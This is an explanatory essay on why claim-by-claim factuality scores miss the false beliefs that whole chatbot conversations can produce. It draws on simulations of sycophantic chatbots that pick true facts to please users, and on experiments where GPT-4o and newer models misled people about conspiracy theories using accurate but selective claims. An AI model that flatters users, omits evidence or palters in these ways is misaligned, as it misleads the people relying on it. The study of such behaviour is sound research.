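# Why Claim-Level Factuality Scores Miss Conversation-Level Epistemic Harm

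## How factuality scores work and what epistemic harm means

Chatbots built on large language models sometimes state things that are false. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and count them with tests called factuality benchmarks. Most of these tests grade one answer to one question, or one statement from a longer reply. But someone asking about a medicine or a tax rule may read several replies, ask again, and form a view of the whole matter. That view can be wrong even when every statement behind it was true, because the chatbot left out other true statements. Methods for measuring the views people form are much less developed than factuality benchmarks.

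### Scoring a text claim by claim

The usual procedure for scoring longer texts comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). A chatbot's reply tends to mix true and false information, often within one sentence. In the paper's data, the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict on the whole text, or even on a sentence, loses most of that detail. *FActScore* therefore scores atomic claims (called "atomic facts" in the paper), which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, so that a checker can look each one up alone. The scoring has four steps.

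1. *Extract.* A language model splits the text into atomic claims. "Mary was the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon" becomes two claims, one for each parent.
2. *Retrieve.* For each claim, a search program pulls passages from a chosen knowledge source, which in the original work was the English Wikipedia.
3. *Label.* A human annotator or a second language model reads the claim next to the passages and marks it "supported" or "not supported".
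4. *Average.* The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

In symbols, if $A_y$ is the set of claims in a text $y$ and $C$ is the knowledge source,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that the model answers; refusals drop out.

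Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, the source does not contradict itself, and every claim matters equally. They chose biographies because facts about people's lives, checked against Wikipedia, come reasonably close to meeting the first two. The third fits biographies less well, since a politician's middle name and fraud conviction count for one point each.

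Human annotators checked biographies that three systems of the time wrote for 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the same basic steps and still weights every claim equally. *MedScore* (2025) adapts the splitting step to free-form medical answers and tests different sources for checking claims, including a medical retrieval corpus and the checking model's own knowledge.

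### Short answers, and the figures developers publish

Other benchmarks avoid long texts. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. A grading model marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Separating non-answers from wrong answers makes it possible to penalize wrong guesses. Under one rule that Wei and colleagues propose, a correct answer earns 1 point, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer $-p$. With $p = 9$, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are correct. The best of the eight models they tested in 2024, OpenAI's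 o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly.

SimpleQA measures how accurately a model answers short factual questions, while FActScore measures what share of the claims in a model's longer text are true. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. The older biography data give some reason to doubt that it does, since claims late in a text were less accurate than early ones in all three systems. SimpleQA also doesn't test which facts a model includes, because each question has only one answer.

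Developers publish factuality figures in system cards, the documents that report test results for a new model. The figures in two prominent cards from September 2026 are not strictly claim-level scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test (no web search) across 41 topics, with three grades much like SimpleQA's. The net score subtracts incorrect from correct answers and counts abstentions as zero; Mythos 5.1 got 0.57. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and gives two rates for the new model: how often a response contains any error, and how often it repeats the flagged error. Both rates are per response, so a response with one error counts the same as a response with nine.

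OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It is hard to tell what these are percentages of. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark, not even the number of test items.

OpenAI has also published figures that count individual claims. In a chart from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of claims by gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. The chart also reports the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (4.8% against 22.0%) and the number of correct claims per response (7.2 against 7.7). The count of correct claims is useful because a model can otherwise score well by stating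 very little. In May 2026, OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant than for GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that collects such announcements and the evidence for them.

### What claim scores are good for

Automated factuality scores are cheap to produce. Checking one biography by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4. Their automated checker then scored 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 by hand. With the right checking method for each system, its scores came within two percentage points of the human scores. The checker is less reliable on a single claim than on an average over many, but models are ranked by their averages. Two versions of the checker, built on different language models, produced scores that correlated at 0.99 across 13 sets of biographies.

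Factuality scores are also repeatable. A developer can run the same prompts against the same source for every new version of a model, without recruiting volunteers or exposing anyone to bad advice. The scores also catch harmful errors, such as an invented trial or a wrong dose, that mislead anyone who believes them. They are still needed even if developers measure users' beliefs as well.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision (how much of what the text states is supported) but not recall (how much of what the text should have stated is there). Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They also warn that the method "may not be suitable" for nuanced text with intentional or implicit deception. They had human writers in mind, but a chatbot can produce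 such text too.

### Ten true sentences about a supplement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a supplement helps with anxiety. (The case and its numbers are invented.) Researchers have run nine trials. In six, with about 40 participants each, people who took the supplement ended up less anxious than people on a placebo. In the other three, with about 400 each, the groups did not differ. The chatbot replies with ten sentences about the six small trials, giving details such as the dose in one, the eight-week length of another, and the fall on an anxiety scale in a third. Every sentence is true, and none states that the supplement works.

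Suppose the pipeline extracts one claim from each of the ten sentences. It finds the published trial behind each claim, marks all ten claims as supported, and returns a score of 10/10. The user reasonably concludes that the supplement works, although the three large trials give good reason to doubt it.

The score cannot reflect this because the formula sums only over $A_y$, the claims that the text contains. If the source supports every claim in a full and fair answer, any subset of those claims also scores 1, including the subset left after deleting the large trials. Reordering the claims does not change the score either. The score can even rank the worse answer higher. A second chatbot that describes all nine trials in ten sentences, but gets the publication year of one trial wrong, scores 9/10 even though its answer would have served the user better.

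Pooling the claims from a longer conversation does not help. If the user asks three follow-up questions and gets thirty more true sentences about the favourable trials, the pooled score is 40/40, and the user is probably more confident than before.

### Conversation-level epistemic harm

The damage in this example lies in what the user ends up believing, so a definition has to start there. Conversation-level epistemic harm is a loss in the accuracy of a user's beliefs that a whole conversation causes, relative to a stated alternative. Write $L(b)$ for the distance between a belief $b$ and the truth, on whatever measure one adopts. Then the harm is

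$$H = L(b_{\text{conversation}}) - L(b_{\text{alternative}})$$

where $b_{\text{alternative}}$ is the belief that the same user would have held if something else had happened, for instance ten minutes with a search engine. A positive $H$ is a harm and a negative one a benefit.

Suppose the supplement does nothing, and the user leaves the chat 80% confident that it works. If a web search would have left the same user 40% confident, the harm is 40 percentage points of accuracy, on the simplest measure. If the alternative is no information, and the user started at 60%, the harm is 20 points. Both figures are correct, so the definition requires the alternative to be stated. The definition also counts a user as harmed if the chat confirms a false belief they already held and a search would have corrected it.

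A chatbot can cause this kind of harm without saying anything false, as the ten sentences show. False statements also do not always cause it, because some have no bearing on the user's conclusion, like the second chatbot's wrong publication year, and sometimes the user does not believe them.

Persuasion is also distinct from epistemic harm, because it can move people towards the truth. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which works covertly through weaknesses in how people decide. They cite work by Costello and colleagues, who found that language models can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories.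 A test that counted every change of mind as harm would penalise a chatbot for doing this. Forbidding only manipulation would not be enough either, because there may be no clear line between it and rational persuasion. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example of a blurred case. An evaluator can check whether a belief moved closer to the truth without first deciding which kind of persuasion moved it.

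Epistemic harm does not require intent to deceive. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked accurate information and produced a plausible sentence. It may have had access to mixed evidence but agreed with what the user seemed to believe, because training had rewarded agreement (researchers call this tendency sycophancy). Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief served. In all three cases, the sentence is the same and has the same effect on a user who believes it. Shi and colleagues therefore define even deception by its effect, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs.

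Jones and Bergen take a similar position but concede a drawback. In ordinary usage deception implies intent, and a definition that omits intent makes it harder to separate random errors from misleading behaviour that responds to rewards or instructions. That is a fair objection, and it matters when choosing a remedy. Shi and colleagues point out that a side effect of training calls for different remedies than a goal the model pursues. The objection matters much less for measuring what happened to the user. The term "epistemic harm" refers only to the user's loss, whatever its cause.

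### Fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion

Shi and colleagues also sort misleading output by mechanism, using categories that draw on philosophers' work on human deception. The supplement can illustrate all of them.

- **Fabrication** is the production of false content: the chatbot cites a 2,000-person trial that nobody ran.
- **Omission** is the failure to give relevant true information: the chatbot leaves out the three large trials.
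- **Pragmatic distortion** is the use of technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or what they imply: the chatbot writes that most trials of the supplement found a benefit, which is true of six out of nine, although the other three had 1,200 of the 1,440 participants.

Omission and pragmatic distortion often occur together. The ten-sentence reply omits a trial, and it also misleads by implication, because readers normally assume that someone who lists the evidence has included the most important part. Neither problem lowers a claim-level score, since a missing trial yields no claim to check and "most trials found a benefit" gets the label "supported".

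Some developers do look for omissions in other ways. Anthropic's automated audits include a rating for "important omissions", facts that the user would clearly find important, though this rating grades a transcript and doesn't measure anyone's beliefs. Benchmark builders have mostly tested for fabrication, as Shi and colleagues found in a survey of 50 benchmarks, and the reason they give is practical. Someone has to specify what the answer should have contained to test for omission, and judge what the listener would infer to test for pragmatic distortion.

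## How a selection of true facts can lead a rational user to a false belief

A more careful reader of the ten sentences about the supplement might have asked why the chatbot described only small trials, but weighing evidence correctly does not always prevent a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who holds a probability for a claim and revises it by exactly the right amount after each piece of evidence, given what they assume about its source. In some of the simulated conversations, this user becomes almost certain of something false, even when the chatbot reports only true facts. The paper aims to explain reported cases of chatbot users sliding into delusion, but the mathematics applies to any false belief.

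### One round of conversation

The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe (they are). The conversation runs in rounds of four steps.

1. *The user voices an opinion.* The model picks it at random in proportion to the user's belief. A user who is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
2. *The chatbot gathers facts.* It privately draws a few facts that bear on the question. In the paper's example these are two headlines, one about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, the other about a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot.
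3. *The chatbot reports one fact.*
4. *The user updates.* The next round starts from the new belief.

Step 3 depends on the chatbot's strategy. An impartial chatbot picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they just voiced, whether or not it is true. If the user has just called vaccines dangerous, it may mention the allergic reaction or falsely claim that the study found a link. The chatbot is sycophantic in a share $\pi$ of rounds and impartial in the rest. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements by Fanous and colleagues that put $\pi$ at 50% to 70% for a range of leading models.

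The factual sycophant is a version of the sycophantic chatbot that can report only true facts. It picks the fact that best supports what the user just said. It represents a chatbot that looks things up and cites its sources but was still rewarded in training for pleasing people.

Neither kind of sycophant is trying to persuade the user of a particular conclusion. If the user expresses the opposite opinion in the next round, the chatbot supports that one instead.

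### The arithmetic of true facts

In the simulations the user starts at 50%, and the chatbot draws two facts a round. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5. If the falsehood were true, the proportions would be the other way round. The user knows all this. A fact pointing towards the falsehood is therefore 1.5 times as likely in a world where the falsehood holds (3/5 divided by 2/5), so Bayes' rule has the user multiply the odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A fact pointing towards the truth divides them by 1.5. If $n$ is the number of facts heard for the falsehood minus the number heard for the truth, then

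$$\text{odds on the falsehood} = 1.5^{\,n}$$

for a user who began undecided and takes the chatbot to be impartial. A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Eleven net facts give odds of 86 to 1, just short of it, and twelve give 130 to 1. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds, because someone that sure might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

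An impartial chatbot seldom leads a user to the false belief. It reports a fact that supports the falsehood in 40% of rounds, and the chance that these facts ever outnumber the facts against it by twelve is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%. The factual sycophant draws its facts from the same world but selects differently which ones to report.

| The two facts in a round | How often | Impartial chatbot reports a fact for the falsehood | Factual sycophant reports a fact for the falsehood |
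|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour the truth | 36% | never | never |
| One favours each side | 48% | half the time | whenever the user has just voiced the falsehood |
| Both favour the falsehood | 16% | always | always |

In nearly half of all rounds, then, the user's own remark determines which way the evidence points. Let $q$ be the user's confidence in the falsehood. If the chatbot flatters in every round ($\pi = 1$), it reports a fact for the falsehood with probability

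$$0.16 + 0.48\,q$$

For an undecided user, this probability is 40%, the same as for the impartial chatbot, so the first answer is no more likely to mislead. The two chatbots' probabilities diverge as the user's belief moves. Once $q$ passes about 71%, the next fact is more likely to support the falsehood than the truth, although most facts in the world support the truth. For a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood, the probability approaches 64%, the share of rounds that contain at least one fact that supports the falsehood.

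Bad luck early on is enough to push a user past 71% confidence in the falsehood, since seeing three more facts for the falsehood than for the truth already gives 77%. If the conversation has no length limit, a user at 77% has a 57% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood with the factual sycophant, compared with under 3% with an impartial chatbot. With the sycophant, the chance is 1% for a user who has instead seen three more facts for the truth. For a user who starts at 50%, it is about 15%, compared with 0.8% with the impartial chatbot.

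A chatbot that flatters only part of the time has a higher tipping point. It is 80% confidence if the chatbot flatters in 70% of rounds, and 92% if it flatters in half. If it flatters in fewer than about 42% of rounds, there is no tipping point, and the evidence leans towards the truth whatever the user believes. Some users still reach 99% confidence, but they need a longer run of bad luck.

Every claim in these conversations is true, so the claim-level score is perfect whether the user ends up certain that vaccines are dangerous or that they are safe.

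### Naive users and informed users

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting, raising $\pi$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Their first user is naive, meaning they assume the chatbot is impartial. When the sycophant can invent facts, the rate of catastrophic spirals rises from almost zero at $\pi = 0$ to 50% at $\pi = 1$. At $\pi = 1$, the answers carry no information about the world, so the user becomes certain of one side or the other depending on which opinion they voiced first.

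Some of that harm could come from the invented facts alone. To test this, the simulations included a chatbot that invents facts at random and ignores the user's opinion. It also misled users, but less often than the sycophant did at every value of $\pi$ above zero. The feedback from the user's opinion to the chatbot's next answer therefore adds to the harm that invented facts cause on their own.

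The factual sycophant misled naive users less often than either chatbot that invents facts, so stopping a model from fabricating reduces the harm. But the factual sycophant still misled users more often as $\pi$ rose, and it did so significantly more often than the impartial baseline even when it flattered in only a tenth of rounds.

The second user is informed. They know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its answers, but they don't know $\pi$, so they estimate both $\pi$ and the answer to the question as the conversation goes on. Catastrophic spirals were much rarer among informed users than among naive ones. On average, informed users learned how sycophantic their chatbot was, and those with a highly sycophantic one discounted its answers, so their confidence stayed near 50%.

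The factual sycophant, which told only the truth, misled informed users more often than the inventing sycophant did. With the inventing sycophant, the rate at which users were misled was above the baseline for $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and declined from 0.6, since users soon notice a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything. With the factual sycophant, the rate kept rising with $\pi$ and was significantly above the baseline from 0.2 upwards.

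Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect statistically when the chatbot uses true facts. The model's numbers support this. An impartial chatbot agrees with an undecided user half the time, and one that always flatters by inventing facts agrees every time. One that always flatters but reports only true facts agrees 74% of the time, because it sometimes has no agreeable fact to report. It takes longer to tell 74% from 50% than to tell 100% from 50%. Detection probably also protects the user less when the facts are true. A user can ignore a chatbot known to invent facts, but the reports of one that uses only true facts are still informative, so a sensible user keeps listening and can still be misled by bad luck.

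This result is easy to overstate, because the rates involved have to be small. For a user with a correct model of the chatbot, the odds on a falsehood, averaged over everything the chatbot might say, stay at their starting value of 1 to 1. Odds that average 1 can reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99. So if chatbots' flattery rates are distributed as the informed user assumes, catastrophic spirals cannot exceed about 1% overall, though they can be more common at particular values of $\pi$. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, whose model of the chatbot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increases among informed users are sometimes small, but reply that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

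### Selection and sequence

The order of a fixed set of facts does not change what an ideal reasoner ends up believing, so order is not what misleads such a user. If twelve facts each multiply the user's odds by 1.5 and five each divide them by 1.5, the final odds are the same in any order. A second naive user with the same prior who read a shuffled copy of the finished transcript would end up with the same belief as the first.

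In a live conversation, the order in which a user hears facts affects which facts the chatbot selects next. Suppose two undecided users each talk to a chatbot that draws one fact for each side in every round. The first user happens to open with a worry about vaccines, hears about the allergic reaction, and rises to 60% confidence in the falsehood. The second opens by saying that vaccines are probably safe, hears about the study, and falls to 40%. The first user is now more likely to voice the worry again, and so to hear another fact that supports it.

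People also respond to the order in which they see the same evidence. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, showed online participants coloured beads from a hidden box, one at a time, and asked after each bead how likely it was that the box was the mostly blue one or the mostly green one. Some eight-bead sequences were the reverse of others. In both studies, participants gave too much weight to recent beads and changed their estimates more when a bead went against their current view.

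The researchers describe this behaviour with a small change to Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating adds the logarithm of the new evidence's odds to the log-odds of the old belief. In their version, the person first shrinks the old belief by a weight $\omega_1$ and also scales the new evidence by a weight $\omega_2$:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \omega_1 \times \text{old log-odds} + \omega_2 \times \text{log-odds of the evidence}$$

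With $\omega_1 = 0.88$, a value from their simulations, a bead counts for about half as much five draws later.

Forgetful reasoning can protect someone from extreme certainty, which complicates the claim by Chandra and colleagues that the ideal Bayesian is an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophant. One of the bead conditions used boxes with a 60:40 split, so each bead was exactly as strong as a fact in the chatbot model. For that condition, the simulations used $\omega_2 = 0.51$. A person with these two weights who heard only facts supporting the falsehood would level off at about 85% confidence, where they would forget as much each round as they learned, and could never reach 99%. They would, however, be more exposed to whatever the chatbot said last.

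Relying on that protection would be rash. In an experiment by Princeton researcher Sarnoff, only about a third of participants showed any dependence on order, and beliefs that people formed step by step tended to grow more extreme. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that researchers largely agree that order matters when people hear two persuasive opinions in turn, but disagree about whether the first or the last has more influence. No general rule yet predicts how the order of a list of true claims would affect a real reader's beliefs.

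### Can a sceptical listener force out the whole truth?

Two of the best-known results in economics about informed listeners seem to conflict. Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the listener in the first, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must by law report the result fully and honestly.

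The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, since each defendant is probably innocent, and convicts 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an imperfect test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the test works and sees that a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough to convict (the model assumes that the judge sides with the prosecutor when the two choices are equally good). So the judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

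Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs after the prosecutor's report average out to the belief before it. In this example, the judge assigns a 0.5 probability of guilt in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, which averages to the original 0.3. Within that limit, the prosecutor can choose whichever distribution of beliefs produces the most convictions.

If the judge acquitted everyone, 70 of the 100 decisions would be correct. With the prosecutor's test, the judge correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, which is again 70. The judge's beliefs are somewhat more accurate than before, since 40 defendants are now known to be innocent. By the earlier definition, the epistemic harm is negative compared with no information and positive compared with the full information a perfect investigation would provide. A speaker can steer a rational listener who knows exactly how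 the speaker selects evidence, but on average the evidence doesn't leave the listener's beliefs less accurate than silence would.

The opposing result is that such a listener can infer everything the speaker knows. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Since the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is left unsaid, the seller does best to disclose the full number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the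 same for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal but not misreport them.

The two results differ in what the speaker knows and when. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses how much an investigation will reveal before knowing the facts, and then reports everything it finds, so the judge has no withheld evidence to be suspicious of. Grossman's seller already knows the facts, and the buyer knows this. A chatbot that retrieves facts and then picks among them is more like the seller, but its users can't rely on Grossman's disclosure result because it depends on conditions that a chat does not meet.

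One assumption is that the listener can detect concealment. Milgrom points out that, in the proof, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A chatbot's user can follow a citation to check that a trial exists, but can't check that the chatbot found no others. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines the case where the buyer is unsure whether the seller has learned anything. A seller with a bad product can then keep quiet and pass for one whose tests were inconclusive, and some information always stays hidden.

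Another condition is that the listener can take in everything. In a second version of the sales model, Milgrom lets the buyer absorb only $k$ of the seller's $N$ observations. Full disclosure is then impossible, and in one equilibrium the seller always reports the $k$ most favourable observations. The buyer still isn't fooled, because they assume that everything unreported is no better than the worst item reported.

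The chatbot model is close to this case, with one fact reported out of two. A user who knew for certain that the chatbot was factual and flattered in every round should multiply the odds of their belief by only 1.31 after an agreeable fact, since the chatbot could probably have found one either way. A disagreeable fact should shift the odds against their belief by a factor of 2.25, because the chatbot would report one only if both facts went against the user. A user who reasoned like this would on average learn the truth faster than from an impartial chatbot. Users in the simulations are misled because they don't know about the selection rule or can't work out exactly what it is.

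Experiments suggest that real listeners are less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence when they lacked repeated feedback. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, because they don't usually find out later what an answer left out.

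A sender can sometimes steer a rational listener even without the prosecutor's binding promise to report everything. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment (2025)* describes a sender who runs several copies of the same experiment and discloses only the most favourable result, or keeps silent if none is favourable. Under certain conditions, the sender does as well as under the prosecutor's arrangement. Everything the sender discloses is true, and the listener draws the correct inference from it.

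### Where the model is too simple

The question in Chandra and colleagues' model has only two possible answers, so the model cannot represent partial truths. Someone asking about a supplement, for example, might reasonably conclude that it helps a little, or that it helps some people. The model also assumes that the user knows exactly how much each fact should count. Real users must judge that themselves, and a chatbot can influence their judgement through its wording, for example by calling a small trial "landmark". The simulations therefore cover omission but leave out most of what Shi and colleagues call pragmatic distortion.

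The supply of facts is also unrealistic. Every round brings two new, independent facts, so the factual sycophant never runs out. The supplement example has only nine trials, so a chatbot that kept returning to the six small ones would be repeating itself. An ideal user would give the repeats no weight, but a real user might not notice that the third enthusiastic summary described the same 40 people as the first.

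Perhaps the most important simplification is that the user has no other source of information. As a rough estimate from the earlier arithmetic, if the user also reads one randomly chosen true fact from elsewhere for every fact from a full-time factual sycophant, the tipping point moves from 71% confidence to 92%. With two outside facts for each of the chatbot's, there is no tipping point. This estimate assumes that the outside reading is impartial, but a user who searches for "vaccine injuries" is selecting facts that favor one side, as the sycophant does.

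In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) study a related model in which belief changes continuously and the quality of the evidence is a separate input. They define a feedback gain, which is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. Below a critical gain, a user with no leaning either way returns to a neutral view. Above it, the neutral view becomes unstable and the user drifts to one of two entrenched beliefs. When the chatbot makes things up, strong, authentic evidence can pull the user out of the false belief. The factual sycophant is harder to counter because its evidence shifts with the user's belief, which adds to the gain.

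Some of that difficulty comes from how Ghosh and colleagues set up their equations. Their factual sycophant can slant its evidence without limit, in proportion to the user's conviction, whereas the one in Chandra and colleagues' model has a suitable fact in only 64% of rounds. A real chatbot is presumably somewhere in between, depending on how much has been written on each side of the question. Neither model uses data from human conversations.

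Ghosh and colleagues also propose a test for sycophancy that would work even on a chatbot that makes only true statements. The tester starts several separate conversations as an undecided user, leaning slightly one way in some and slightly the other way in the rest, and compares the evidence the chatbot gives. If the evidence conflicts between conversations, the chatbot may be choosing facts to suit the user.

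## What experiments show about misleading people with true statements

The simulated user who talks to the factual sycophant reasons perfectly and has no other source of information. Real people reason imperfectly and can consult other sources, so we need experiments to measure how far true statements mislead them. Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a seller is paltering if a buyer asks about a car's brakes and the seller says the car passed its last inspection, but doesn't mention the grinding noise that began a week later.

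The most direct evidence that chatbots can do the same comes from Costello and colleagues. Their earlier work found that language models can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. In a January 2026 paper, which they later extended, they also had a model argue that the theories were true.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory with accurate claims

The first three studies had 2,724 participants, all adults in the United States. Each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against the theory. People could send up to ten messages and on average sent four or five. Afterwards they rated their belief again.

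In the first two studies, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. The first study used a copy of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to refuse as little as possible, and the second used the ordinary model. Both versions were about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. In the third study, the researchers instead told the ordinary model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments".

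Costello and colleagues measured accuracy much as *FActScore* does, except that a language model with web access scored each checkable claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). A conversation's accuracy was the average score of the claims, typically 10 to 20, that supported the side its model was assigned.

In the third study, the two sides were almost equally accurate, with average scores of 90 and 91. People who heard the case against their theory became about 11 points less confident in it, while people who heard the case for it became 4.6 points more confident (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6). A developer looking only at the claim scores could not have distinguished the two kinds of conversation.

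Costello and colleagues conclude that the model appears to palter, or mislead with true statements. It could not fabricate evidence, but it could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true claims to imply something false. To give an example that is not from the study, someone arguing that NASA faked the Moon landings can truthfully say that the agency seems to have erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, without adding that recordings of the television broadcast survive. Costello and colleagues call the truth of each claim "local" and the truth of the overall conclusion "global", and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

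The participants don't seem to have been wary. Across the experiments, those who heard the case for a theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose more.

### What the accuracy instruction achieved

The instruction to be accurate still cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds compared with the earlier studies, and arguments against the theories worked as well as before.

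Part of the reduction came from the model abandoning its task. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to argue for a theory, it made no real attempt to. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in the conversations where the model failed to argue for it.

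The rest of the reduction came from weaker arguments. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 57% to 64% as large as in the first two studies. The averages imply a rise of nearly 8 points in these cases. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the abandoned attempts, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. Weaker arguments alone would have cut the effect by about 40%, and the abandoned attempts brought the total reduction to two-thirds.

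One plausible explanation for both results is that a model that has to be accurate soon runs out of things to say in favour of a typical conspiracy theory, because most of the true facts count against it. If this is right, an accuracy instruction should protect people less on questions with plenty of true material on both sides, such as the one about the supplement for anxiety. The experiments with conspiracy theories can't settle this.

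Corrections also worked. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a warning that the model might have used false information, and talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that had the transcript and was told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards they typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. But ordinary users get no such warning, and a fact-checker has nothing to flag when the claims are accurate.

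### Could a few false claims explain the effect?

Some claims can be false even when the average score is 90 out of 100. If fourteen claims score 96 and a fifteenth scores close to zero, the average is still 90, and the fifteenth may be the one that persuaded the user.

Costello and colleagues therefore looked separately at the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the model was told to argue for a theory. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on frequent false claims. But these groups were small (94 conversations in the third study), and the researchers decided on the analysis after seeing the data.

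Participants also chose their own theories, and the accuracy of the model's claims varied by topic, so some conversations in the most accurate quarter may have been about theories with more truth in them. The topics ranged from a faked Moon landing to the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and believing a theory more strongly clearly makes someone's views less accurate only if the theory is false.

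A language model graded each claim separately, which adds some uncertainty. The third study was also exploratory, and the researchers did not register its analysis in advance. Its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two studies. This age difference weakens comparisons between the studies, including the estimate of a two-thirds reduction. It does not affect the comparison between the two sides within the third study, because participants were randomly assigned to hear one side or the other.

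In a fourth study, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the model was told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |

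The GPT-5.2 result supports factuality scores. The model rarely made false claims, and it lowered people's belief in the theories, mostly because it ignored its instructions and argued against the theories. Among the other three models, claim accuracy would have been a poor guide to their effect on belief. Claude Opus 4.6's share of false claims was about half that of the other two, but it raised belief at least as much as they did.

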